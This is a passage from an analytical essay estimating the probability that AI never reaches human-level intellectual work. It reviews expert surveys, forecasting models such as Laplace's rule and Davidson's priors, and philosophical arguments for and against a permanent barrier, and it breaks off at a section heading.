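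People who think "never" is likely may also be less willing to answer surveys. AI Impacts mentions a very small informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. AI Impacts thinks this figure is unlikely and would have little effect on the results even if it were true. But when only 15% of people respond, a tenth of the rest is 8.5% of everyone invited, which is more than half the number who answered. If most of that tenth stayed away because they think human-level AI is impossible, the true share of researchers who believe in "never" would be far higher than any of these surveys could show. But they may have had other reasons, such as a dislike of forecasting or of the group that runs the survey, and nobody seems to have checked.

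Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. In the 1972 poll, about as many computer scientists expected it within 20 years as expected it in 50, and it did not exist by 1992. Six voters at AI@50 expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by 2016. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them.

Grace and colleagues compared their newer surveys with the one from 2016 and found that the expected dates for 15 of 18 individual tasks had also moved later.

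Since 2022, most of the errors have been in the other direction. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers expected to wait 45 years for an even chance of HLMI. By the 2024 survey, that had fallen to 18 years, with the largest drop between consecutive surveys coming between 2022 and 2023. Ord mentions a chart of Metaculus forecasts in which the average expected wait for AGI falls from about 50 years to about five over just five years. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how well-known forecasters' median dates have changed since 2023, but its chart ends in 2046, so it doesn't cover "never".

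The Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the best model could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The panel forecast the longest such time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two.

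Some forecasts in this period have also been too optimistic, or may soon prove to be. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. By late 2026, AI still failed too many long professional tasks to fit that description, though his forecast extends through 2027.

All of these errors were about dates. A group that is wrong by twenty years in either direction could still be right that AI will eventually reach the milestone, and the 50 people who voted "never" in 2006 have not yet been proved wrong. The record weakens the argument for "never" that experts have been promising human-level AI for decades while AI has come no closer to it. The early promises were wrong, but in the past few years experts have more often been surprised by how fast AI improved.

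The table shows the upper limit that each forecast puts on the probability of "never". A poll that only counts how many people answer "never" sets no limit, because it doesn't record how likely any respondent thinks "never" is. For surveys that asked for probabilities, the limit applies to the median respondent unless the table says otherwise. Where respondents had to assume that science would continue, the limit excludes futures in which civilisation ends before AI gets that far.

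| Group | Date | Question | Figure | Survival assumed? | Highest "never" it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 computer scientists | 1972 | Intelligence at adult human level | 25 (per cent or people) said more than 50 years | Not stated | No limit |
| 123 voters at AI@50 | 2006 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said "never" | Not stated | No limit |
| 170 experts from four groups | 2012–13 | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | 16.5% said the chance would never reach 90% | Yes | 18%, as an average |
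| 80 respondents | 2016 | Superintelligence | 25% said "never" | Not stated | No limit |
| AI researchers, two questions combined | 2023 | Doing all tasks or all occupations | 80% by 2103 | Only for tasks | 20% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, in two groups | 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Yes | 50% |
| | | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2098 | No | 50% |
| Panel of experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | Not stated | About 20% |
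| Scott Alexander | 2026 | Doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 75% by 2045 | Not stated | 25% |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 90% within 100 years | Not stated | 10% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | Matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 90% some time after 2050 | Not stated | 10% |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AGI | 3.9% said it cannot be achieved | Not stated | No limit |

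## How is a probability of "never" calculated?

Most expert surveys give only an upper limit on the probability of "never". To estimate the probability itself, a forecaster has to decide whether the cumulative probability keeps rising towards 100% after the last year in the survey or levels off at a lower value, in which case the difference from 100% is the probability of "never".

Which of these happens depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that AI reaches the threshold if it hasn't done so yet. With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the curve reaches 63% after 100 years and 99.3% after 500, and eventual success is certain. If the hazard starts at 1% but halves every century, perhaps because researchers try the most promising ideas first, the curve never gets above 87%, which leaves 13% for "never". In general, the curve levels off below 100% only if the hazard shrinks fast enough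 that the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total.

Forecasts for the next hundred years can't show which kind of curve is right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance within 50 years and 75% within 100. Both of these curves fit her answers, with t in years:

F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/50)

F(t) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−(t/50.6)^1.5))

After 200 years the first curve is at 94% and the second is at 80%. The first keeps rising towards 100%, but the second stays at 80%, which implies a 20% chance of "never". The forecaster's answers fit both curves equally well.

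### What curve fitting does to the survey answers

Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts shows how much the gamma distributions that Grace and colleagues fitted can change an individual answer. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit therefore reduced the probability left for later dates and "never" combined from 10% to 0.02%.

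The error came partly from how Grace and colleagues measured fit. They minimised the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. This method treats the difference between 90% and 99.98% as small, although the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski judges that it produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. The combined forecast hardly changed when he tried a measure that penalises such errors more heavily, two other standard families of curves, and a family of his own that passes through all three points.

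That supports the median dates but doesn't help estimate the probability of "never". Like the gamma distribution, every curve he tried rises to 100% by definition, so the curves agree about the far future because they all assume that "never" is impossible.

The method of combining respondents' answers made much more difference. When Adamczewski took the median of the fitted curves for both questions together, the forecast reached 80% in 2103. When Grace and colleagues averaged the curves for full automation of labour, the forecast didn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of sceptics keeps the average low for centuries. Adamczewski used the median but has very little confidence that it is the better choice. A quarter of the fitted curves in his combined forecast were still below 25% in 2103.

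The form accepted only numbers, but some respondents may have tried to answer "never" anyway. Of those asked when full automation would be 90% likely, half said 100 years or less and 85% said 500 years or less, yet the average answer was about a million years. A few people must have entered many millions. They may have been joking, or they may have meant "never".

### Laplace's rule of succession

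Another approach uses the record of failure instead of opinions. AI research is usually said to have begun with the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, so people have tried for about 70 years without reaching the threshold. The French mathematician Laplace studied a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about it is that it has risen every day so far.

Applied to AI, his method assumes that each year has the same chance p of success, and that p is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p, this is

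∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that, after n years of failure, the next m years will fail too:

P(m more failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With n = 70, the chance of failing for another 74 years, until 2100, is 71/145, or 49%. For another 1,000 years, it is 71/1,071, or 6.6%. As m grows, this chance approaches zero, so the rule gives "never" a probability of zero.

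This follows from the starting assumption that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which gives any single value zero probability. "Never" requires p to be exactly zero. Failures can make small values of p more likely, but they can't raise the probability that p is exactly zero. After a million years without success, the rule would still imply that success is certain eventually, though only after a very long further wait. Carnap's systems of logic have the same fault.

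The rule also gives far too high a chance of success at the start. Before any research has taken place, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. These early figures depend on the unit of time. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%. After 70 years of failure, the unit hardly matters. The chance of failing until 2100 is 49.0% if those years are counted as 70 yearly trials, and 48.6% if they are counted as 840 monthly ones.

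### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation, that fixes the first of these faults. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has yet built AGI, and he asks what that person should believe. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition covers more tasks than the threshold does, but it doesn't specify a speed.

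The main change is to the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. Davidson estimated this chance from comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 of these technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. From this and three other comparisons, he favours a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100 per year, with a central figure of 1/300, though he calls all the arguments fairly weak.

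If the first-trial probability is 1/g, the chance of m more failures after n becomes

P(m more failures) = (g − 1 + n)/(g − 1 + n + m).

Setting g = 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With g = 300 and 70 years of failure, the chance of still having no AGI in 2100 is 369/443, or 83%, and the chance of still having none 1,000 years from now is 27%. Statisticians call this distribution of waiting times beta-geometric. A geometric distribution describes the wait when every trial has the same known chance of success, and a beta distribution describes uncertainty about that chance.

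A second input controls how fast failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Laplace's rule works as if researchers had already observed one success and one failure before they began. Davidson lets the number of these "virtual successes", v, vary between 0.5 and 1. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(g + n/v). With g = 300 and n = 70, that is 1/370 if v is 1 and 1/440 if v is 0.5. Seventy years of failure should barely change the mind of someone who always expected the work to be hard, since a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 falls only to 1/1,070 if v is 1.

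The third input is the year to start counting from, usually 1956. The fourth is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, or a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a system. Researchers and computing power have grown quickly, so each coming year contains more trials under the last two definitions. The central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

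Combining these, Davidson estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). These figures are much lower than most experts' forecasts because the isolated forecaster has never seen an AI system and doesn't know that AI now does acceptable work on most short text-based tasks. The estimates are a starting point, and anyone who has looked at the technology should move a long way from them.

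They are more useful for showing how estimates for the far future depend on the choice of trial. The table gives the chance that AGI still doesn't exist after a given number of years of effort since 1956, if the first-trial probability is 1/300. The last two columns assume that the number of researchers grows until about 2100 and then stays constant.

| Years of effort | Calendar years, v = 1 | Calendar years, v = 0.5 | Researcher-years, growing 4.3% a year | Researcher-years, growing 12.9% a year |
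|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% | 67% | 40% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% | 51% | 32% |
| 1.2 million | 0.02% | 1.1% | 41% | 28% |

(The formula gives 0.02% for the last row of the first column. Davidson prints 0.002%, which seems to be a slip.)

With researcher-years, the chance of failure hardly falls after the first few centuries. Once the number of researchers is constant, each new trial requires 1% as much work as people have already done, so after a million years the next trial takes another 10,000 years. All four columns eventually reach zero, so none of them allows for "never". But a civilisation that lasted a million years would still have about a one-in-three chance of ending without AGI, because it ran out of time.

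### Adding a chance that it is impossible

To let the curve level off, Davidson adds a second hypothesis, that AGI is impossible, and gives it a probability of its own. Each year without AGI then makes this hypothesis a little more likely. Let q be its probability at the start, and S the chance that AGI would still be missing after n years if it is possible. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is impossible becomes

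q / (q + (1 − q)S).

Suppose q is 20% and the first-trial probability is 1/300. By 2020, after 64 years, S is 299/363, or 82%, so the chance that AGI is impossible has risen to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82), or 23%. By 2026 it is just under 24%, and each further year of failure adds about 0.05 percentage points. It would reach 27% in 2100 and pass 50% around 2850.

The increase depends on how soon the forecaster expected success. The same 20% would have grown to 29% by 2020 with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and to 67% with 1/10. With Laplace's 1/2 it would have grown to 94%, although the only new evidence was that a hard project had gone 64 years without success. Davidson takes such large increases as a sign that the high first-trial probabilities are wrong, which seems right.

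Davidson was mainly interested in 2036, and the extra hypothesis matters little for that date. Giving it a probability of 20% lowers the calendar-year forecast from 4.2% to 3.2%. For "never", it matters more than anything else in the model, because without it the probability would be zero. Davidson gave it 10% in his central estimate, a number he chose by intuition rather than from data. The model can only show how to revise that number.

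Counting years without success is also a crude way to revise the probability of "never", because it gives 2026 the same weight as 1966. Progress is better evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has to pass ten levels of difficulty to reach the threshold, and there is a 20% chance that a lasting barrier blocks one of them, with each level equally likely. If AI has passed seven, any barrier must be at one of the last three. At the start, the chance of a barrier at one of those three was 6% and the chance of no barrier was 80%, so the probability of a barrier is now 6/86, or 7.0%. If AI passes the eighth level too, the probability falls to 4/84, or 4.8%.

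A long halt would raise the probability of a barrier again. Suppose AI stays stuck below the eighth level, and would have a 10% chance of passing it each year if there were no barrier there. The probability of a barrier somewhere is then 11% after ten years, 39% after thirty, and 83% after fifty. Fifty years of failure are much stronger evidence of a barrier here than in the calendar-year model because success seemed close.

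The result depends on where a sceptic expects the barrier to be. Someone who placed the whole 20% at the tenth level would still put "never" at 20% after AI had passed seven levels, or nine. But he would need a reason for choosing that level, and he would have to choose it before seeing which levels AI passed. Otherwise he could move the barrier up after every success, and his estimate would never have to fall.

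### Multiplying many steps

A forecaster can also split the goal into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is in use on a large scale. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met. They also give rougher figures for 2100.

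| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | no longer an obstacle |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it by then | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
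| War doesn't prevent it by then | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it by then | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it by then | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low result. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%, so a forecaster who slightly underestimates every step will greatly underestimate the total.

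The most likely mistake is to forget that the steps are correlated. Whatever helped the world through the first five will probably help with the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. If the chances had instead risen with each success, from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the total would have been 14%. Davidson gives an extreme example of assuming independence. If AGI has a thousand independent parts and researchers have finished 997, those successes don't change his model's estimate of how hard the last three will be.

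Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did allow for this. They say they would have given the growth of chip production a probability far below 46% if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps, and they raised the risks of war and regulation because the arrival of AGI would alarm governments. But they seem not to have adjusted every estimate this way. They put the risk of a depression at about 0.5% a year, which matches their count of one technology-slowing depression in 200 years of US history. An economy in which machines can already do nearly all work for less than $25 an hour should be very different from the US economy of those 200 years.

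Critics also object that a list of necessary steps leaves out alternative paths. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could manage with clumsy robots. When strengths can offset weaknesses, requiring success at every step is too strict. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five are above average only 3% of the time, but their total may still be above average half the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and that their only narrow assumption is that the hardware will be electrically powered semiconductors. They weigh software needs against hardware progress within the cost step, but they don't let success in one of the other steps make up for failure elsewhere.

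The lowest figure, 16% for running costs, is the most doubtful. It rests on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations per second, while Davidson uses a colleague's median estimate of 10^15, which is at least 100,000 times lower. For text-based work, the comparison with brains matters less each year because people can now measure the cost of running models that do it.

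Reaching the threshold doesn't require robots, a low price or mass production. Leaving out those three steps raises the 2043 figure from 0.4% to 9%, and the 2100 figure from 41% to 61%. The new figures are rough, because the remaining estimates were conditional on the omitted steps, but they show that most of the pessimism about 2043 concerns cost, robots and factories.

Even if the 0.4% estimate for 2043 is correct, we can infer very little from it about "never". The same two people, using the same method, gave a figure a hundred times higher for 2100. They write that AGI is possible and likely, and that their result is no reason to expect its promise to stay unfulfilled for ever. In a similar example from Davidson, three independent parts of AGI remain unsolved in 2020 and Laplace's rule applies to each. The chance of finishing all three is then 0.8% by 2036 and 22% by 2120, and it keeps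 rising towards 100%.

Most of the ten obstacles matter less over longer periods. A war that delays research by thirty years can prevent transformative AGI by 2043 but have little effect on whether it arrives by 2143. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that over a long period such events matter only if they cause a "durable inability to produce, or lack of interest in, transformative AGI". To estimate the probability of "never", a forecaster can therefore drop every obstacle that only causes delay and keep the few that could be permanent.

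### Three factors

The permanent obstacles are the three routes to "never": a lasting barrier, a lasting decision not to build, and a permanent end to civilisation. AI reaches the threshold at some point if it avoids all three, so

P(never) = 1 − P(no lasting barrier) × P(not renounced for good) × P(reached before a permanent end).

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The second is the chance that people don't permanently give up the technology, given that it is possible. The third is the chance that AI does most intellectual work many times faster than people before civilisation ends, given that this is possible and people haven't permanently given up the technology. Using the overall chance that civilisation survives instead would include futures in which a barrier or a ban had already ruled out such AI.

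This calculation also multiplies steps, but the objections to the longer list apply less to it. Its three factors leave out no alternative path, because each covers every kind of AI, every builder and every century. Splitting one factor into ten and being a little too cautious about each would still make success look unlikely and "never" look likely.

If the chances of failure at the three stages are a, b and c, the formula becomes

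P(never) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

which is slightly less than a + b + c when all three are small. An error of one percentage point in any of them then changes the answer by almost one point, so the largest and least certain of the three deserves the most work.

Temporary obstacles still have some effect, through the third factor. If a technical dead end lasts eighty years, or a treaty holds for two centuries before it collapses, civilisation has to survive that much longer before AI can reach the threshold. A ban in force when civilisation ended would count as renunciation only if it would otherwise have lasted for ever. Slow research also lengthens the time that civilisation has to survive. In the slower researcher-year column of the table, the chance of failure falls only from 51% after 10,000 years to 41% after 1.2 million. If progress became that slow, there would be no barrier in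 the strict sense, but the outcome would depend heavily on how long civilisation lasts.

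## Is there a barrier that would stop AI for good?

To be permanent, a barrier would have to block every method of building AI in every future century, and it would have to keep AI from doing most text-based tasks. AI could reach the threshold without ever writing a great novel or answering the hardest questions in mathematics. Most published arguments that AI is impossible are about a machine with a mind like a person's, which is a more demanding goal.

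Current systems already do acceptable work on more than half of short text-based tasks that come with the necessary information, so any argument for a permanent barrier that implies they can't must contain a mistake. Arguments that AI will never manage long projects or unfamiliar situations are harder to dismiss.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence it can't prove. A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For each such system, Gödel constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved that sentence, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

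In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) concluded that minds are not machines. He reasoned that a computer that proves theorems follows some formal system, so there is a Gödel sentence it can't prove, yet a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas later described this as "a schema for constructing a disproof". For any machine proposed as a model of the mind, he would look for its Gödel sentence. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books and suggested that human understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

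The usual reply is that the person knows less than Lucas supposes. She can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but one that reproduced all of a mathematician's reasoning would be far too complicated to check. Such a system might also be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes.

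Most specialists seem to find such replies convincing. The philosopher Raatikainen lists Putnam, Boolos, Davis, Shapiro and Feferman among those who have argued that the Gödelian arguments fail. Feferman, a logician, did so in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book. IAI's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* treats Penrose's version as the most persuasive but still rejects it.

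Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, AI could still do most text-based work. Accountants, for example, never have to decide whether the Gödel sentences of their own minds are true. A machine could prove every theorem people have published and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. And if human understanding depends on some unusual physical process, engineers might build a machine that uses the same process, which would still count as AI.

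### Skill that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an objection that applies to far more of ordinary work. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that experts don't work by following rules. A chess master sees at once which moves matter, but couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner do the same. Rules also need further rules about when to apply them, and at some point a person has to rely on judgement. If computers can only follow rules that programmers have written, they will never draft a tactful letter or notice the clause in a contract that will cause trouble.

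Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time. But to conclude "never", he would have to assume that a computer can do only what a programmer can spell out. The researchers Frey and Osborne still relied on that assumption in 2013, when they estimated which jobs computers could take over. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) quotes their forecast as one that deep learning overturned. In deep learning, a program adjusts billions of numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody has to state any rules. Language models write tactful letters, although no one can explain step by step how they do it.

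Dreyfus thought neural networks more promising than written rules, but doubted that, without human bodies and needs, they could generalise as people do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues that machines with common sense will need the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to form abstractions and analogies. The lack of these may well explain why some work, such as guessing what a client really wants, is hard for AI. It doesn't show that machines can't acquire the knowledge, from text or in some other way.

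### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who has run an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have made the most detailed recent case for "never". In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and they argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system. They conclude that no computer, however fast, will reproduce what the system does.

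Their main technical claim is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, what happens to one member over a long time matches the average over all members at one time. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, while a player who has won half of them has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, so it is a poor guide to any one player's result.

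Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has a similar weakness. Good results on training data reliably predict later results only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases turn up as often as they did in the training data. Human life keeps changing the distribution, so a model that has worked well is not guaranteed to keep doing so.

That is true, but people have no such guarantee either. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, asks in what sense people cope with hurricanes or stock-market crashes, since they use rough models, often computer models, and get many things wrong. If rough models are good enough for coping, AI can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either, so AI doesn't have to. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same point about self-driving cars.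 Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, but the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Likewise, to do most intellectual work, AI only has to succeed about as often as a competent person.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no one can copy the brain, because the brain is a complex system. Simon replies that this confuses copying one particular brain with building something of the same type. It may be impossible to forecast to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but people can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Rapaport adds that human abilities vary, so a machine only has to come within the human range, and it can do so by quite different methods.

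He also objects that their book often claims only that *existing* or *known* mathematics can't model complex systems, which leaves open whether future mathematics could. He found that the book lists just three kinds of computable logic, although there are several more, including one that researchers had studied for some 40 years at the university where he and Smith both worked. If they overlooked that, they may have overlooked other possibilities.

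In an earlier version of their argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that there can be no mathematical models of the behaviour in human dialogues, and therefore no programs that reproduce it. A few years later, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, which weakens that argument. They can reply that chatbots imitate only part of human dialogue, and in 2026 they do describe language models as partial models of complex systems. But they also grant that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people review the output carefully. A partial model is enough to meet the threshold if it can do most intellectual work without that review.

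Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on new material unlike anything in their training data, and future tests can check this. They are right that many older tests were unsound. An OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model often failed found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. But AI has recently helped to prove some new theorems, which can't have been in any model's training data. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a flawed test of an AI ability is not evidence that the ability is impossible.

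If their argument worked, it would rule out an artificial human mind and probably some work in fast-changing situations, such as a long negotiation. It is much less clear that the argument would rule out checking a company's accounts, drafting contracts and writing software, which make up a large share of intellectual work.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove mathematically that engineers can't in practice create human-like intelligence by machine learning. The argument concerns how the amount of computing needed grows with the size of a problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if, for every method of solving it, the number of steps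 eventually grows something like 2ⁿ.

In the proof, an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She only needs a reasonable chance of finding a program that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would.

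Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem gives her examples with yes-or-no labels and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. She has to find out which is true. She could run her method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved Perfect-vs-Chance intractable, so Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method.

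Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that this is flawed, because it works only if her method can learn from *any* set of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. Some of those sets are designed to be impossible to learn from, such as the output of a good encryption program. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. In chess, for instance, the rules alone exclude most moves. Her method may therefore work on human behaviour even if it fails on some other sets of examples.

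The mathematics in the proof uses no facts about people, so the same proof would show that machines can't learn to sort photographs into dark and bright. Machines can learn this, so the proof doesn't establish its conclusion.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour *is* learnable. He thinks a valid proof that it isn't would need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for the inductive biases of real learning systems, which make some patterns easier for them to find than others. The proof might be repaired by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out algorithms by hand, including encryption. But a human colleague without the secret key can't predict the coded message either, and jobs don't require that ability.

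The theorem is also hard to reconcile with how children learn. Every child learns to behave like a person from limited experience, so the learning problem must be manageable for a system that starts with the right structure. Engineers may not find that structure, but the proof gives no reason to think they can't.

Taken at face value, the theorem would rule out more text-based work than Gödel's would. Van Rooij and colleagues say that language, reasoning and problem-solving are each as hard to reproduce as the whole mind. But they limit their forecast to the next few decades and grant that human-like machines are possible in principle. The threshold also doesn't require human-like behaviour, since a contract can be good even if no human lawyer would have worded it that way.

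### The argument from the brain

The main reason to think there is no lasting barrier is that human brains already do this work. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Human brains do text-based intellectual work.
2. A brain is a physical system, and its work depends on nothing non-physical.
3. An artificial physical system could do the same work.
4. People can find out how to build one.

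Nobody disputes the first premise, and the leading critics accept the second. Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as strict materialism, and van Rooij and colleagues assume for their proof that thinking is a form of computation. Penrose also looked to physics for what he thought computers lacked.

Some defenders of AI support the third premise with the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. Both points are correct, but the premise doesn't require such a simulation. A calculator does arithmetic without simulating a brain. It would be very surprising if only living brain tissue could draft a contract.

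The fourth premise is the weakest. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Similarly, a theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but, as Landgrebe and Smith note, it doesn't show that training will ever find the right network.

Erdil uses the brain to put limits on how hard the search could be. He estimates that a brain does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life. AI developers have been able to use that much computation for training since about 2023, and on most tasks they have at least as much data as a person sees. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The brain's algorithm can't be very long, because the genome that encodes it holds less than 100 megabytes of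 relevant information, and evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find it.

These limits show that the search is finite, but not that people could complete it. Erdil guesses that AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total. He then assumes, conservatively in his view, that the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, giving about a 20% chance of success, which he halves to allow for errors in the model.

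The same assumption gives a much less optimistic result for the far future. A billion chips that each did 10¹⁵ operations per second would do about 3 × 10³⁴ operations in a thousand years. The range from 10³⁰ to that total covers only 4.5 of the fifteen powers of ten, so the chance of success would be 30%. Chips a million times as fast would raise it to 70%.

This is too pessimistic. The figure of 10⁴⁵ is a physical ceiling on all the useful computing in the history of evolution, which was not directed towards intellectual work. Researchers can study working brains and build on earlier AI. They can also use more data and computing power to make up for an algorithm less efficient than the brain's. Current models already do this and have come a long way towards the threshold, and Erdil expects the first human-level systems to work the same way.

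### Copying a brain instead

If researchers never discovered how to design such a machine, they might still build one by copying a brain. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working simulation of it. Nobody would have to understand why the simulation was intelligent, so this approach replaces the fourth premise with the premise that people can measure a brain and simulate its parts well enough.

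The technology for simulating a human brain is far from ready. In 2024 the FlyWire research consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Besides the wiring, a simulation also needs data on how strongly each connection acts and how the connections change with experience. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

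But whole brain emulation could take centuries and still count against "never." It would be blocked for good only if people could never measure the relevant details of the brain, or if the brain's work depended on details too fine to simulate. Simon mentions another route, clusters of living neurons that researchers grow and program. If thinking required some property that silicon lacked, these clusters would probably have it.

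### Methods that stall

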